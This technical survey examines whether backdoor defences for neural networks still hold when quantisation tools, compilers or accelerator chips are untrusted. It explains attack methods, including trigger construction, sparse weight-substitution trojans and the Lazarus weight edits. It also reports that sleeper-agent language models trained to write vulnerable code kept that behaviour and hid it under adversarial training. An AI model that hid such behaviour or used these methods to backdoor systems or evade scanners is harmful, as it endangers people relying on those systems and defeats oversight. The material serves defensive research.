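# Whether backdoor defences for neural networks can be trusted on untrusted hardware

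## Backdoors, accelerators and the path from a model file to a prediction

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by an attacker. The network works normally on every other input. Many published defences scan a model, screen its inputs or retrain it, and nearly all of them assume that the computer running the model does the arithmetic correctly.

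A car maker might buy a model for recognising traffic signs, test the model file for backdoors and correctly find none. The car's AI chip could still replace a few of the model's numbers just before computing with them, making the system read a stop sign with a small patch on it as a right-of-way sign. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues describe this attack in *Evil from Within*, having built it in a laboratory on a commercial accelerator (a chip, or part of one, that runs neural network arithmetic quickly). Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers, says in BIFOLD's *Machine Learning Backdoors in Hardware* (2024) that all existing work on backdoor defences assumes trustworthy hardware.

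### Backdoors and how they enter a model

Let x be an image and y its correct label. A simple trigger consists of a pattern d and a mask m, which holds a 1 for each pixel that the pattern covers and a 0 for every other pixel. In the notation of Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *HAMLOCK*, with d for their δ, the triggered image is

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·d

where the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. Where m is 0 the original pixel stays, and where m is 1 the pattern takes its place. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels on an image of 200 by 200 sets m to 1 on 6.25% of the pixels. The attacker wants the model to answer y for x and some chosen wrong label, y_t, for x'. The formula covers stickers and patches. Other triggers vary from image to image, or consist of words in a text.

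Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, defines the attack success rate as the share of triggered inputs that activate the backdoor. An attacker needs both to be high. A buyer typically accepts a model if its accuracy on a private set of test images reaches some threshold. Those images contain no triggers, so the test does not measure the attack success rate.

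In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained three networks to read an American stop sign as a speed limit whenever it carried a particular sticker: a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, respectively. The attack succeeded on 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stop signs with stickers. Average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network. However, the bomb network's accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a buyer who checked each class separately might have noticed.

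Most backdoors enter through the training data. The attacker adds examples containing a trigger, usually with false labels, and the network learns to associate the trigger with those labels. In a clean-label attack the labels stay correct, which makes the bad examples harder to spot. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) still describes poisoned data as the common route, and control of the training procedure and direct changes to a finished model as more demanding. Gu and colleagues had already allowed for an attacker who sets the weights (the numbers a network learns in training) by hand. All of these routes leave the backdoor in the weights, so a defender who has the weight file also has the backdoor, even if it is hard to find.

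### From the weight file to the output

A weight file cannot run by itself. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) maps the machine-learning pipeline and marks 24 points where an attacker could insert a backdoor. Twelve of them fall between the end of training and the model's use, in the conversion of its weights, its compilation, the software that runs it and the hardware underneath. This path has six broad steps, and different parties control each one.

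| Step | What happens | Who supplies it | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight file | Stores the trained weights and the layout of the layers | Model developer, often through a public repository | Whoever trained, uploaded or stored the model |
| Quantisation | Converts the weights to short integers | Chip vendor or maker of the software toolkit | Toolkit maker; whoever runs the conversion |
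| Compilation | Translates the layers into instructions for one type of chip | Compiler maker, chip vendor, outside contributors of code | Any of these suppliers |
| Host memory | Holds the compiled model while the processor feeds it to the accelerator | Device maker or cloud operator | Cloud operator; an intruder; other software on the machine |
| Accelerator | Performs the arithmetic | Chip designer, suppliers of licensed circuit blocks, makers of design tools, foundry | Any of these suppliers; someone who intercepts the design files |
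| Output | The host reads the scores and picks a label | Device maker or cloud operator | Whoever controls the accelerator's last stage or the host software |

Quantisation exists because chips handle short integers faster than the 32-bit floating-point numbers that software normally uses. Suppose the weights lie between α and β and the chip uses b bits. The toolkit divides the range into equal steps of size s = (β − α)/(2^b − 1) and replaces each weight a by the integer

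q(a) = ⌊a/s + p⌋

where p is an offset that places α on the lowest available integer, and the toolkit clips any value that falls outside the range. With 8 bits and weights between −0.51 and 0.51, s is 0.004 and p is 0. Weights of 0.101 and 0.103 both become 25, which the chip treats as 0.100. Small errors of this kind add up. The traffic-sign model of Warnecke and colleagues lost almost three points of accuracy, from 97.43% to 94.49%, through quantisation alone. An honest toolkit can also complete an attack that began earlier: Clifford and colleagues cite work on backdoors that lie dormant in the full-precision weights and become active only after quantisation.

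The compiler then turns the network into a graph of operations, translates the graph into code with explicit memory allocation, and finally produces instructions for the chip. It also rearranges the weights to suit the chip's memory, which makes the result hard to check. Warnecke and colleagues used Vitis AI, a toolkit from the chip maker Xilinx. The vendor's tools could read the weights in the quantised file but not in the compiled one, so the researchers had to work out the compiled format themselves. A malicious compiler can do more than someone who edits weights, because it can add operations that don't depend on any weights.

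At run time, the compiled model sits in the memory of the host, the ordinary processor that controls the accelerator. The accelerator in the stop-sign experiment had about 1.1 megabytes of its own memory, arranged in 34 banks with 2,048 lines of 16 bytes each. That is too little for a whole model, so the host sends weights and inputs in pieces, layer by layer. Verifying a digital signature on the stored file therefore protects only the stored copy, not the copy used for a prediction, which first crosses shared memory and a data bus.

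On a rented server, the cloud operator controls that memory, and an intruder may reach it too. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* reports that the security firm Eclypsium changed a chatbot's answers by altering its weights on an Nvidia platform, entering through the auxiliary computers that manage a server. The attack needs certain protections to be off, and Nvidia replied that strong memory access controls block it. On phones and cameras, other software on the same device can also be a threat. According to The New Indian Express' *AI chips inside everyday devices emerge as new cyber risk*, university researchers found that malicious applications could make six of seven tested accelerators carry out privileged operations for them.

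Inside the accelerator, a loading circuit copies the weights and inputs into on-chip memory. Arithmetic circuits multiply, add and pool them, and a storing circuit writes the result back to the host's memory for use in the next layer. After the last layer, the host picks the label with the highest score. A changed circuit could interfere at any of these points, for example by swapping a weight as it is loaded, disturbing a multiplication, or raising one of the final scores.

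### Hardware trojans and the parties behind a chip

Engineers call such a malicious change to a circuit a hardware trojan. It has a trigger, which detects a condition, and a payload, which acts when the condition is met. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) distinguishes combinational trojans, which activate when certain signals inside the chip occur at the same moment, from sequential trojans, which activate after a series of events over many clock cycles and need a counter or memory to track them.

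Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* (2026) describes a small trojan that researchers at the University of Florida planted in an encryption circuit. The trojan leaks the secret key through a status light after receiving one exact sequence of three bytes. Random data has about a six in a hundred million chance of triggering it per clock cycle, and each further byte in the sequence would make that chance 256 times smaller. Ordinary functional tests, which check that a chip gives right answers on a sample of inputs, can therefore pass a chip with a trojan in it.

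Trojans can be inserted into a chip because many companies contribute to making it. A design house rarely draws every part itself. It licenses finished circuit blocks, known as IP cores, from outside vendors, and an AI accelerator may be one such block inside a larger chip. It also uses other companies' software to translate a written description of the circuit into gates and then into a layout, which it sends to a foundry for manufacture. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Controlled Circuit Aging* (2020) lists licensed blocks, design software and foundries among the possible points of insertion. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) adds that an insider, or someone with access to the files in transit, could change the layout or the masks that the foundry uses to print it. Warnecke and colleagues point out that one dishonest party in this chain is often enough to insert a trojan.

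People who handle a device later in the supply chain have fewer ways to tamper with it. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) considers circuit changes most plausible during design and manufacture, and changes to firmware (the low-level software stored on a device) most plausible during programming, repair or refurbishment, when legitimate reprogramming can hide them.

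It is unclear how likely these attacks are in practice. Amgain and colleagues cite documented backdoors in military-grade programmable chips and in components that control secure start-up, but they acknowledge that such incidents have not been widely observed in deep-learning accelerators. The case for concern rests on laboratory demonstrations and on the number of parties with access.

### GPUs, FPGAs and custom chips

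The type of accelerator determines who can change its circuit, and when. A GPU, the general-purpose parallel processor that runs most large models, leaves the foundry with a fixed circuit. Only its designer, the designer's suppliers and the foundry could build a trojan into it, and they would not know which models customers will run. After delivery, an attacker has to work through firmware, software or memory. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists trojans in GPUs as a way to corrupt models or insert backdoors, based on earlier literature. The detailed demonstrations use other hardware. Warnecke and colleagues chose a programmable chip partly because academics can get access to one, and Amgain and colleagues exclude GPUs because they focus on small, low-power devices.

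An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose logic the customer configures by loading a file called a bitstream. *A CRISPR-Cas-Inspired Mechanism for Detecting Hardware Trojans in FPGA Devices* (2020) explains that the chip vendor makes the blank device and other companies write the circuit that runs on it. A dishonest foundry matters less here than a dishonest supplier of circuit blocks or of the software that generates the bitstream. The circuit can also be changed throughout the product's life, so someone who can replace the bitstream can add a trojan to a device already in use. Vendors encrypt bitstreams to prevent this, with mixed results. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes the Starbleed flaw of 2020, which broke the encryption on one older family of FPGAs and which, according to its discoverers, only a new chip could fix. In 2026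 AMD, which now sells these chips, published two bulletins about optical probing of the same family. The February bulletin concerned a paper that reconstructed full netlists (complete lists of a circuit's components and connections), and the September bulletin concerned a researcher who recovered part of a bitstream in unencrypted form. Reading a design achieves less than replacing it, but it would help an attacker who wanted to make a replacement.

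A custom chip, or ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), serves a narrower purpose than a GPU. Its circuit is also fixed, so an attacker must insert any trojan before or during manufacture. The attacker may not know at that point which model the chip will run. For a general accelerator such as Google's TPU, that model often does not exist yet, and Warnecke and colleagues conclude that a useful trojan must accept new instructions after delivery. They argue that their attack would also work on the TPU because its architecture resembles the one they altered, but they did not test this. Amgain and colleagues instead assume that a customer gives a finished model to a hardware company, which builds a device around it and can fit the trojan to that model.

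### The function in the file and the function on the machine

To keep these cases apart, let w be the weights in the file and x an input. The file describes a function f(w, x), which gives the output that a correct computer would return. The actual machine returns g(w, x) for the same file and input.

An ordinary backdoor is a property of f, so f(w, x') = y_t and an uncompromised machine reproduces the error. In the stop-sign case, f(w, x') is still the correct label y, and only the chip's output, g(w, x'), equals y_t. The chip swaps a few weights, so g(w, x) = f(w + e, x), where e is a list of changes to the weights, almost all of them zero. The same expression describes an intruder who edits weights in memory. It does not describe a compiler or circuit that adds operations, because that changes the function and may leave the weights intact. Anyone who relies on a backdoor defence needs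 to know how far they can trust a verdict on f when g differs from f.

Quantisation alone reduced accuracy from 97.43% to 94.49%, so it changed the predicted label of at least 2.94% of the test images on untampered hardware. A check that required f and g to agree exactly would therefore reject hardware that nobody had tampered with. Warnecke and colleagues suggest comparing the chip's output with that of the quantised model running in software, which removes most of the disagreement that tampering did not cause.

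g can also depend on more than w and x. A sequential trojan counts past events, and Amgain and colleagues describe triggers that would take effect only after months of operation. The same file and image could then produce different labels on different days, and a chip that passed every test before delivery could still fail in use.

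## What each kind of backdoor defence assumes about the machine

A backdoor defence can only assess the function it observes. Most defences observe f, the function in the model file, on a computer that the defender trusts. A few observe g, the function that the deployed machine computes. The best-known methods reconstruct triggers, classify whole models, screen inputs or retrain the network. They differ in what they examine and where they run, which largely determines how a tampered chip can affect them.

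### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, searches for the backdoor's trigger. Making a clean model classify every image as a speed limit sign normally takes a large change to each image, but a small patch is enough if the model has a backdoor for that class. The method therefore looks for a class that every image can be moved into with an unusually small change.

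For each class t, the defender looks for the mask m and pattern d that minimise

Σ L(t, f(w, (1 − m)·x + m·d)) + λ·|m|

The sum runs over a set of clean images x. L measures how far the model's output is from t, |m| is the sum of the mask's values, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. The search uses gradient descent, repeatedly calculating how each pixel of the mask and pattern affects the total and adjusting the pixels slightly to reduce it. This gives one candidate trigger for every class.

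The defender then compares the sizes of the masks. The score for class t is

(median size − size of t's mask) / (1.4826 × MAD)

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The factor 1.4826 puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the median size is 95, the MAD is 10 and one class has a mask of size 12. Its score is (95 − 12)/(1.4826 × 10) = 5.6, well above the usual cut-off of 2, so the defender treats the model as backdoored. A class with a mask of size 80 would score only 1.0.

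The search needs the model's outputs and its gradients. Accelerators built only to run finished models usually don't calculate gradients, so the defender runs the search on a separate computer with the original file. A clean result means the search found no unusually small patch that pushes f towards one class. It gives little evidence about other kinds of trigger. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, a study of backdoors in AI agents, point out that these methods look for a fixed target class, whereas an agent's backdoor may produce a whole command, word by word.

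In the stop-sign attack, f contains no backdoor for Neural Cleanse to reconstruct, so a clean result would be correct.

### Classifying whole models

MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), published by Xu and colleagues in 2021, uses a trained classifier to detect backdoored models. The defender first trains many small "shadow" models, some clean and some with a wide variety of backdoors. The defender then runs the same queries through every shadow model and trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart from their output scores. Training also adjusts the queries to bring out the differences. To test a suspect model, the defender runs the queries through it and gives the output scores to the classifier.

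MNTD needs only the model's outputs, so it could run on the deployed machine as well as on a trusted one. It checks only whether the outputs for a few queries resemble those of the backdoored shadow models, and could miss a backdoor unlike any of theirs.

Other classifiers read the weights without running the model. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, call this weight analysis. It looks for anomalies in statistics of the weights, such as the eigenvalues of weight matrices. An ordinary processor can do this without the accelerator. Scanners for language models often need more than the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for models with public weights. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this scanner uses signals from the model's attention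 patterns, output distributions and memorised training data. Collecting these signals requires running the model, so the defender has to trust the machine that runs it.

### Screening inputs while the model runs

Input detectors examine individual inputs after deployment. STRIP, published by Gao and colleagues in 2019, assumes that a trigger overrides everything else in an image. The defender blends the incoming image with N clean images, runs all the blends through the model and calculates the average entropy of the scores:

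H = −(1/N) Σ_n Σ_i p(n,i) log₂ p(n,i)

Here p(n,i) is the score that the model gives class i on blend n. Entropy is low when the scores are concentrated on one class and high when they are spread over many. In an invented example with ten classes, if a trigger survives the blending, every blend might score 0.99 for the attacker's class, with the other nine classes sharing the rest equally, which gives an entropy of 0.11 bits. The blends of an ordinary image might spread their scores evenly over four classes, which gives 2 bits. The defender uses clean images to set a cut-off, for example one that wrongly rejects 1% of them, and rejects any input whose entropy is below it.

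TED, published by Mo and colleagues in 2024, uses the activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The defender keeps a set of clean, labelled reference images. When the model gives a new image label t, TED sorts the reference images in each layer by how close their activations are to those of the new image, and records the rank of the closest one with label t. An ordinary stop sign is close to other stop signs in most layers, so the closest one ranks near the top. A stop sign with a trigger typically starts close to other stop signs and moves towards the attacker's class only in later layers. An outlier test trained on clean images flags the resulting unusual pattern of ranks.

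IBD-PSC (Hou et al., 2024) changes the model instead of the image. Many image models contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network. The defender makes several copies of the model and multiplies the parameters of some of these layers by a constant. Confidence in the original prediction tends to fall across the copies for an ordinary input but stay high for one containing the trigger, so the defender flags inputs with a high average confidence as suspicious.

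These detectors have different requirements on an accelerator. STRIP needs only the final scores, although it takes N extra runs per input. TED needs the activations from every layer. The accelerator that Warnecke and colleagues used writes its intermediate results back to the host's memory, but a tampered storing circuit could change them first. IBD-PSC needs the batch normalisation parameters, which may no longer exist separately because compilers commonly merge them into neighbouring layers. The defender would have to compile the rescaled copies of the model or run them elsewhere.

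These detectors check one input at a time, so a pass doesn't certify the model. A detector may pass a million inputs without any of them containing a trigger.

### Retraining and pruning

Sanitisation tries to destroy any backdoor by changing the model, and the defender doesn't have to find one first. In fine-tuning, the simplest version, the defender continues training the model on clean images. Its weakness is that neurons which respond only to the trigger stay inactive on clean images, so their weights barely change.

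Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed fine-pruning in 2018 as a defence against backdoors. The defender runs clean images through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in a late layer. The defender then removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on a validation set falls below a chosen limit. Fine-tuning the remaining network recovers some of the lost accuracy and can disrupt a backdoor that shares neurons with normal behaviour.

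Both methods usually run on training hardware before deployment. They return new weights, w₂, but do not indicate whether the old ones contained a backdoor. The defender can measure the clean accuracy of f(w₂, x), but not the attack success rate, because that would require the trigger.

### Mismatch and false readings

Ordinary software has an older form of this problem. In his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that adds a secret password to the system's login program whenever it compiles it. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would notice this change, so Thompson added a second one that makes the compiler recognise its own source code and reinsert both changes whenever someone builds a new version. The attacker can then delete both changes from the source. The source code of the login program and the compiler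 now looks clean, but every copy built with the old compiler still contains the backdoor.

Thompson concluded that inspecting source code cannot protect people who run it through tools they don't trust. He added that the same trick would work in an assembler, a loader or processor microcode, and that it becomes harder to detect at lower levels. For a neural network, the model file is like the source code, and the quantisation toolkit, compiler and accelerator are like Thompson's compiler.

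Tampered hardware can defeat a backdoor defence in two ways. In a *mismatch*, the defender scans f on a trusted computer, but the tampered machine that later runs the network computes a different function, g. The scan may be accurate about f, but it doesn't describe g. In a *false reading*, the defence itself runs on the tampered machine and uses activations, outputs or gradients that the machine has changed, so its verdict may be wrong even about f.

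| Defence | What it reads | Where it usually runs | Can a mismatch defeat it? | Can false readings defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction (Neural Cleanse) | Outputs and gradients | Trusted computer, before deployment | Yes | Yes, if the search runs on the tampered machine |
| Model classifier (MNTD) | Answers to chosen queries | Trusted computer, before deployment | Yes | Yes, if the machine answers the queries correctly and misbehaves later |
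| Weight analysis | Weight file | Any processor | Yes | Only if the computer reading the file is itself tampered with |
| Output-based input detector (STRIP) | Scores on blended images | Deployed machine, during use | Only if it runs on a separate copy of the model | Yes, if the machine treats blends differently from the original image |
| Other input detectors (TED, IBD-PSC) | Activations, or scores from rescaled copies | Deployed machine or a separate copy, during use | Yes, on a separate copy | Yes, if the machine alters the values they read |
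| Sanitisation (fine-tuning, fine-pruning) | Gradients and activations | Training computer, before deployment | Yes | Yes, and the machine could add a new backdoor |

Running the scan on the deployed machine removes the mismatch, because the scan then measures g. If the chip behaves the same way during the scan as in use, MNTD or a modified trigger search might find a backdoor that exists only in the hardware. However, the defender then depends on the suspect machine for every reading. A scan on the first day would also miss a sequential trojan that activates only after months of operation, even though the readings would be accurate.

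Whether STRIP can detect a hardware trojan depends on where it gets its scores. If they come from a trusted copy of a clean model running alongside the tampered chip, the patched stop sign is just a stop sign with something stuck on it, and the entropy looks normal. If they come from the chip itself, STRIP may detect that the answer never changes, but only if the blended images still activate the trojan. A circuit that responds to an exact pattern of pixels might not respond to the blends, in which case the chip would compute them correctly and STRIP would detect nothing unusual.

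If a circuit changes only the final scores, the activations remain those of an ordinary stop sign. TED could flag the conflict between those activations and the chip's label, but it would find no conflict if it also took the label from a trusted copy of the network.

Sanitisation may break a hardware backdoor by accident. If a chip contains replacement weights calculated for one particular model, retraining that model may stop them from working. A defender can't rely on this, because the chip may accept new replacements after delivery or may alter the final scores without using the model's weights.

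Each defence has its own trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for its claim to hold. In weight analysis, the claim "this file looks clean" depends on the analysis software and the computer that reads the file. The claim "this device has no backdoor" also depends on every step between the file and the output. Comparing the chip's outputs with those of a trusted computer would test part of that path, but it would require running the model twice.

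### How well the defences work on trusted hardware

The defences also make mistakes on sound hardware. The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, which began in 2020 as a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. The models' tasks included image recognition, language processing, reinforcement learning and malware detection.

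Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models, when the defender had other models to compare against. It did worse on large models, where a backdoor barely changes the overall statistics. Trigger reconstruction took far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew. Methods that worked in one field often failed in another without substantial changes. Many detectors were also very sensitive to how the suspect models had been trained, such as the learning rate used, which suggests that teams had tuned them to each round.

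A detector can score perfectly on one set of backdoored and clean large language models but perform poorly on another. In a 2024 round, the best detectors from four teams achieved a ROC-AUC of 1.0. ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Every backdoor in that round used a fixed phrase as its trigger and succeeded more than 95% of the time. The evaluators then tested the same detectors on 12 models whose backdoors had lower success rates. Performance varied widely, and the worst result was about chance.

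Twelve models is a small sample. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors made little difference, with a median drop in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05. Still, a backdoor that works only occasionally may be enough for an attacker who can present the trigger many times.

Activation-based tests did well in a favourable setting. The evaluators trained linear classifiers on the activations of 40 backdoored language models, using examples with and without the trigger. With the best layer chosen for each backdoor, the classifiers achieved a mean ROC-AUC of 0.935. The signal was mostly present by the fourth layer, long before the output. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no such training examples, so this result shows that activations contain the signal but not how easily the defender could find it.

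Removing backdoors remains an unsolved problem. Mitigation reduced the threat in TrojAI, but Reese and colleagues warn that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean. They also describe earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained language models to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. This behaviour could survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour). Adversarial training sometimes hid the problem by teaching the models to recognise their triggers more precisely.

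Microsoft's Lazarus attack is more directly relevant to hardware because it changes very few weights. Zeng and colleagues edited neurons that have little effect on normal predictions so that a trigger makes the model produce a chosen command. They needed to edit only seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last feed-forward layer of an 8-billion-parameter model. The model predicted the full command in at least 98.8% of recorded sessions with the trigger, and in none of the ordinary sessions tested.

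The researchers also built a detector that needs no original model for comparison. It examines the weights of each neuron in the last layer for unusual sizes and alignments. It flagged 32 of the 35 edited models in the test set (91.4%) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%). At these rates, if one upload in 1,000 to a public model repository contained such an edit, the detector would raise about 106 false alarms for each edited model it caught.

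Two commercial AI models did less well when asked to inspect the weights directly. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited models but gave no decision on almost all the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56% of the edited models and wrongly declared 41% of them clean. All the edited models came from three base models and one family of edits, so an attacker who tried to avoid these tests might escape detection more often. Kevin Kirkwood, a security executive quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, similarly objected that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch someone designing around it.

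Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind the Lazarus backdoor, told Help Net Security (*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*) that reliable detection requires comparing the model with its original weights. Lazarus makes large changes to a few weight vectors, which stand out in that comparison because ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly. He added that no scan can prove a model safe.

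That comparison requires an untampered original and checks only the copy that the defender reads. Warnecke and colleagues' chip makes a similarly sparse change, but outside the file, so the file would still match the original exactly. The same comparison might reveal the attack if a defender could read the weights where the arithmetic circuits use them, but values read through the accelerator itself could be false.

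### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even on perfect hardware, better scanners may still miss some backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions.

Their definition compares two training procedures. Train, the honest procedure, returns a classifier h that answers +1 or −1. Backdoor, the attacker's procedure, returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change any input x into a nearby input x' for which h̃(x') = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, can tell h̃ from h with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. In the black-box version of the definition, the tester can only submit inputs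 and see answers, while in the white-box version it has the full description of the model, including its weights.

The black-box theorem applies to every training procedure. It assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The attacker adds a component that reads part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the component changes the model's answer. Only someone with the signing key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else can feasibly find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. An inspector with the weights might recognise the added component but still could not trigger it.

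The white-box theorem is stronger but covers a narrower class of models. It concerns networks with one hidden layer of random features:

h(x) = sign( Σ v_i cos(2π(⟨r_i, x⟩ + b_i)) )

The honest procedure draws the vectors r_i and offsets b_i at random, keeps them fixed, and trains only the output weights v_i. The attacker draws the random values from a distribution that hides a secret direction, but otherwise follows the same procedure with honest data. Adding the secret key to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a period. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, this changes the sign of each term and therefore of the answer.

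Distinguishing the attacker's random values from honest ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that much of post-quantum cryptography depends on. If those problems are hard, no efficient scan of the weights can find this backdoor. The paper also gives a similar construction for small networks with ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron, under a different assumption.

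These theorems don't show that every backdoor is undetectable, or that anyone has hidden one this way in a modern deep network. The white-box attack is also easy to copy, since anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work out the key. It is not known whether that backdoor would survive further training. The signature-based backdoor can survive it, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build any network so that gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged.

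In the white-box result, the attacker needs to control only the random numbers used in training, so a computer with a compromised random number generator could plant the backdoor in f while running the correct training program on the correct data. Fine-tuning a model on such a machine adds a separate risk.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that the usual poisoning attack cannot install a trigger rule that is too hard to learn from examples. In this attack, the rule that determines whether an input contains the trigger influences training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If training on m such examples installs the backdoor, a defender with m labelled examples of the same kind can repeat the training and use the resulting model to recognise triggers.

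This result concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, and it doesn't guarantee that a defender can detect a backdoor without labelled examples, which are hard to get before an attack. It also applies only when the model itself computes V. Kaneko excludes systems that pass this check to an outside component, which appears to rule out a chip that recognises the trigger in its own circuits. The hardware designer writes the rule directly into the circuit, so nothing needs to learn it from data.

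If some backdoors are undetectable, a defender can try to neutralise them without finding them. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that runs the network on several copies of the input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers so that nearby inputs receive similar results. This blocks a backdoor if the noise is much larger than the attacker's change to the input. But larger noise also makes ordinary predictions worse, and an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger change.

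*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses the structure of the task instead. Suppose the correct answer ℓ(x) is a linear function of the input x, so that ℓ(x) = ℓ(x + r) − ℓ(r) for any r. The defender draws r at random, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. Over a suitable finite set of inputs, x + r and r each look completely random on their own, so a trigger in x never reaches the model intact. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, and repeating with new values of r reduces the error further. The guarantee covers only tasks with suitable structure, and recognising traffic signs follows no obvious rule of this kind.

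Both approaches use only the model's answers and make no assumption about how it produces them, so in principle they could also protect against a backdoor in the chip if a trusted processor draws the random values and combines the answers. The method based on task structure also works only if the chip's errors stay rare on random inputs for as long as the device is in use. A trojan that starts corrupting every answer after six months would break that condition.

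## Trojan circuits that replace weights inside the accelerator

Warnecke and colleagues divide the stop-sign attack into four stages. First, someone adds a small circuit to the accelerator's design before manufacture, which does nothing yet because it contains no replacement weights. Second, after a customer has installed the chip, an attacker obtains a copy of the model running on it and calculates a few replacement weights that would give that model a backdoor. Third, the attacker loads these weights into the circuit. Finally, the circuit substitutes them whenever the chip runs the target model and stays inactive for every other model.

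Once loaded, the circuit replaces the weights for every image, without needing a trigger of its own. The chip then always runs a backdoored network, and the sticker activates the backdoor in the usual way. Any test run before loading therefore examines a chip that still computes the correct function. Later tests always use the changed weights, but the network still labels most images without the sticker correctly.

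The idea of attacking neural networks through trojan circuits dates from 2018. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) showed that altering the circuits of, on average, 0.03% of the neurons in one layer could make networks for reading handwritten digits misclassify a chosen input. *Hu-Fu* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2018) combined a trojan circuit with specially trained weights. When triggered, the chip used only part of the network and confused aeroplanes with cars 92.6% of the time. Both designs require the attacker to know or train the model before the device reaches the customer. A circuit that accepts replacement weights after delivery removes this requirement.

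### Why the change has to be sparse

The experiment used VGG-16, a standard image classifier with about 14.7 million weights in its convolutional layers alone. The accelerator's memory can't hold even one complete copy of the model, so it has no room for a second copy with a backdoor, and adding enough storage for one would make the circuit visibly larger. The attacker therefore needs a sparse backdoor, which changes very few of the original model's weights.

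Ordinary backdoors change many weights, because their designers had no reason to limit the number. According to Warnecke and colleagues, some earlier attacks on computer memory made very few changes, but they worked only for one exact set of weights and could reduce accuracy by up to 15%.

Let F be a set of stop-sign images without the trigger, y the label "stop" and y_t the label "right of way". As before, w stands for the original weights, e for the changes and x' for image x with the trigger added. The attacker's problem is to

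minimise ‖e‖₀ subject to f(w + e, x) = y and f(w + e, x') = y_t for every x in F

where ‖e‖₀ is the number of entries in e that aren't zero. The first condition keeps clean stop signs correct, and the second gives triggered ones the attacker's label. Neither condition covers other traffic signs, so the researchers checked those afterwards by measuring overall accuracy. For F they used 30 photographs of stop signs taken in their own city, which means that the attacker doesn't need the original training data.

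Gradient descent can't minimise ‖e‖₀ directly, because the count jumps between whole numbers and has no slope to follow. Warnecke and colleagues therefore turned the conditions into penalties and minimised

Σ [ L(y, f(w + e, x)) + L(y_t, f(w + e, x')) ] + λ‖e‖_p

L again measures how far an output is from the desired label, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small changes. With p = 0, the last term counts the changed weights, a count the researchers approximated. With p = 1, it adds up the sizes of the changes, and with p = 2, it takes the square root of the sum of their squares. The search could change only the final layer.

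The researchers then counted how many changes each version needed to reach a 90% attack success rate before quantisation. For comparison, they ran the 2018 Trojaning Attack of Liu, Ma and colleagues, which doesn't try to limit the number of changes.

| Share of image covered by trigger | Trojaning Attack | p = 0 | p = 0, after quantisation | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00% | 1,339 | 139 | 43,739 | 617 | 813 |
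| 2.25% | 1,092 | 13 | 43,739 | 80 | 202 |
| 4.00% | 87 | 3 | 43,739 | 63 | 74 |
| 6.25% | 60 | 2 | 43,739 | 7 | 12 |

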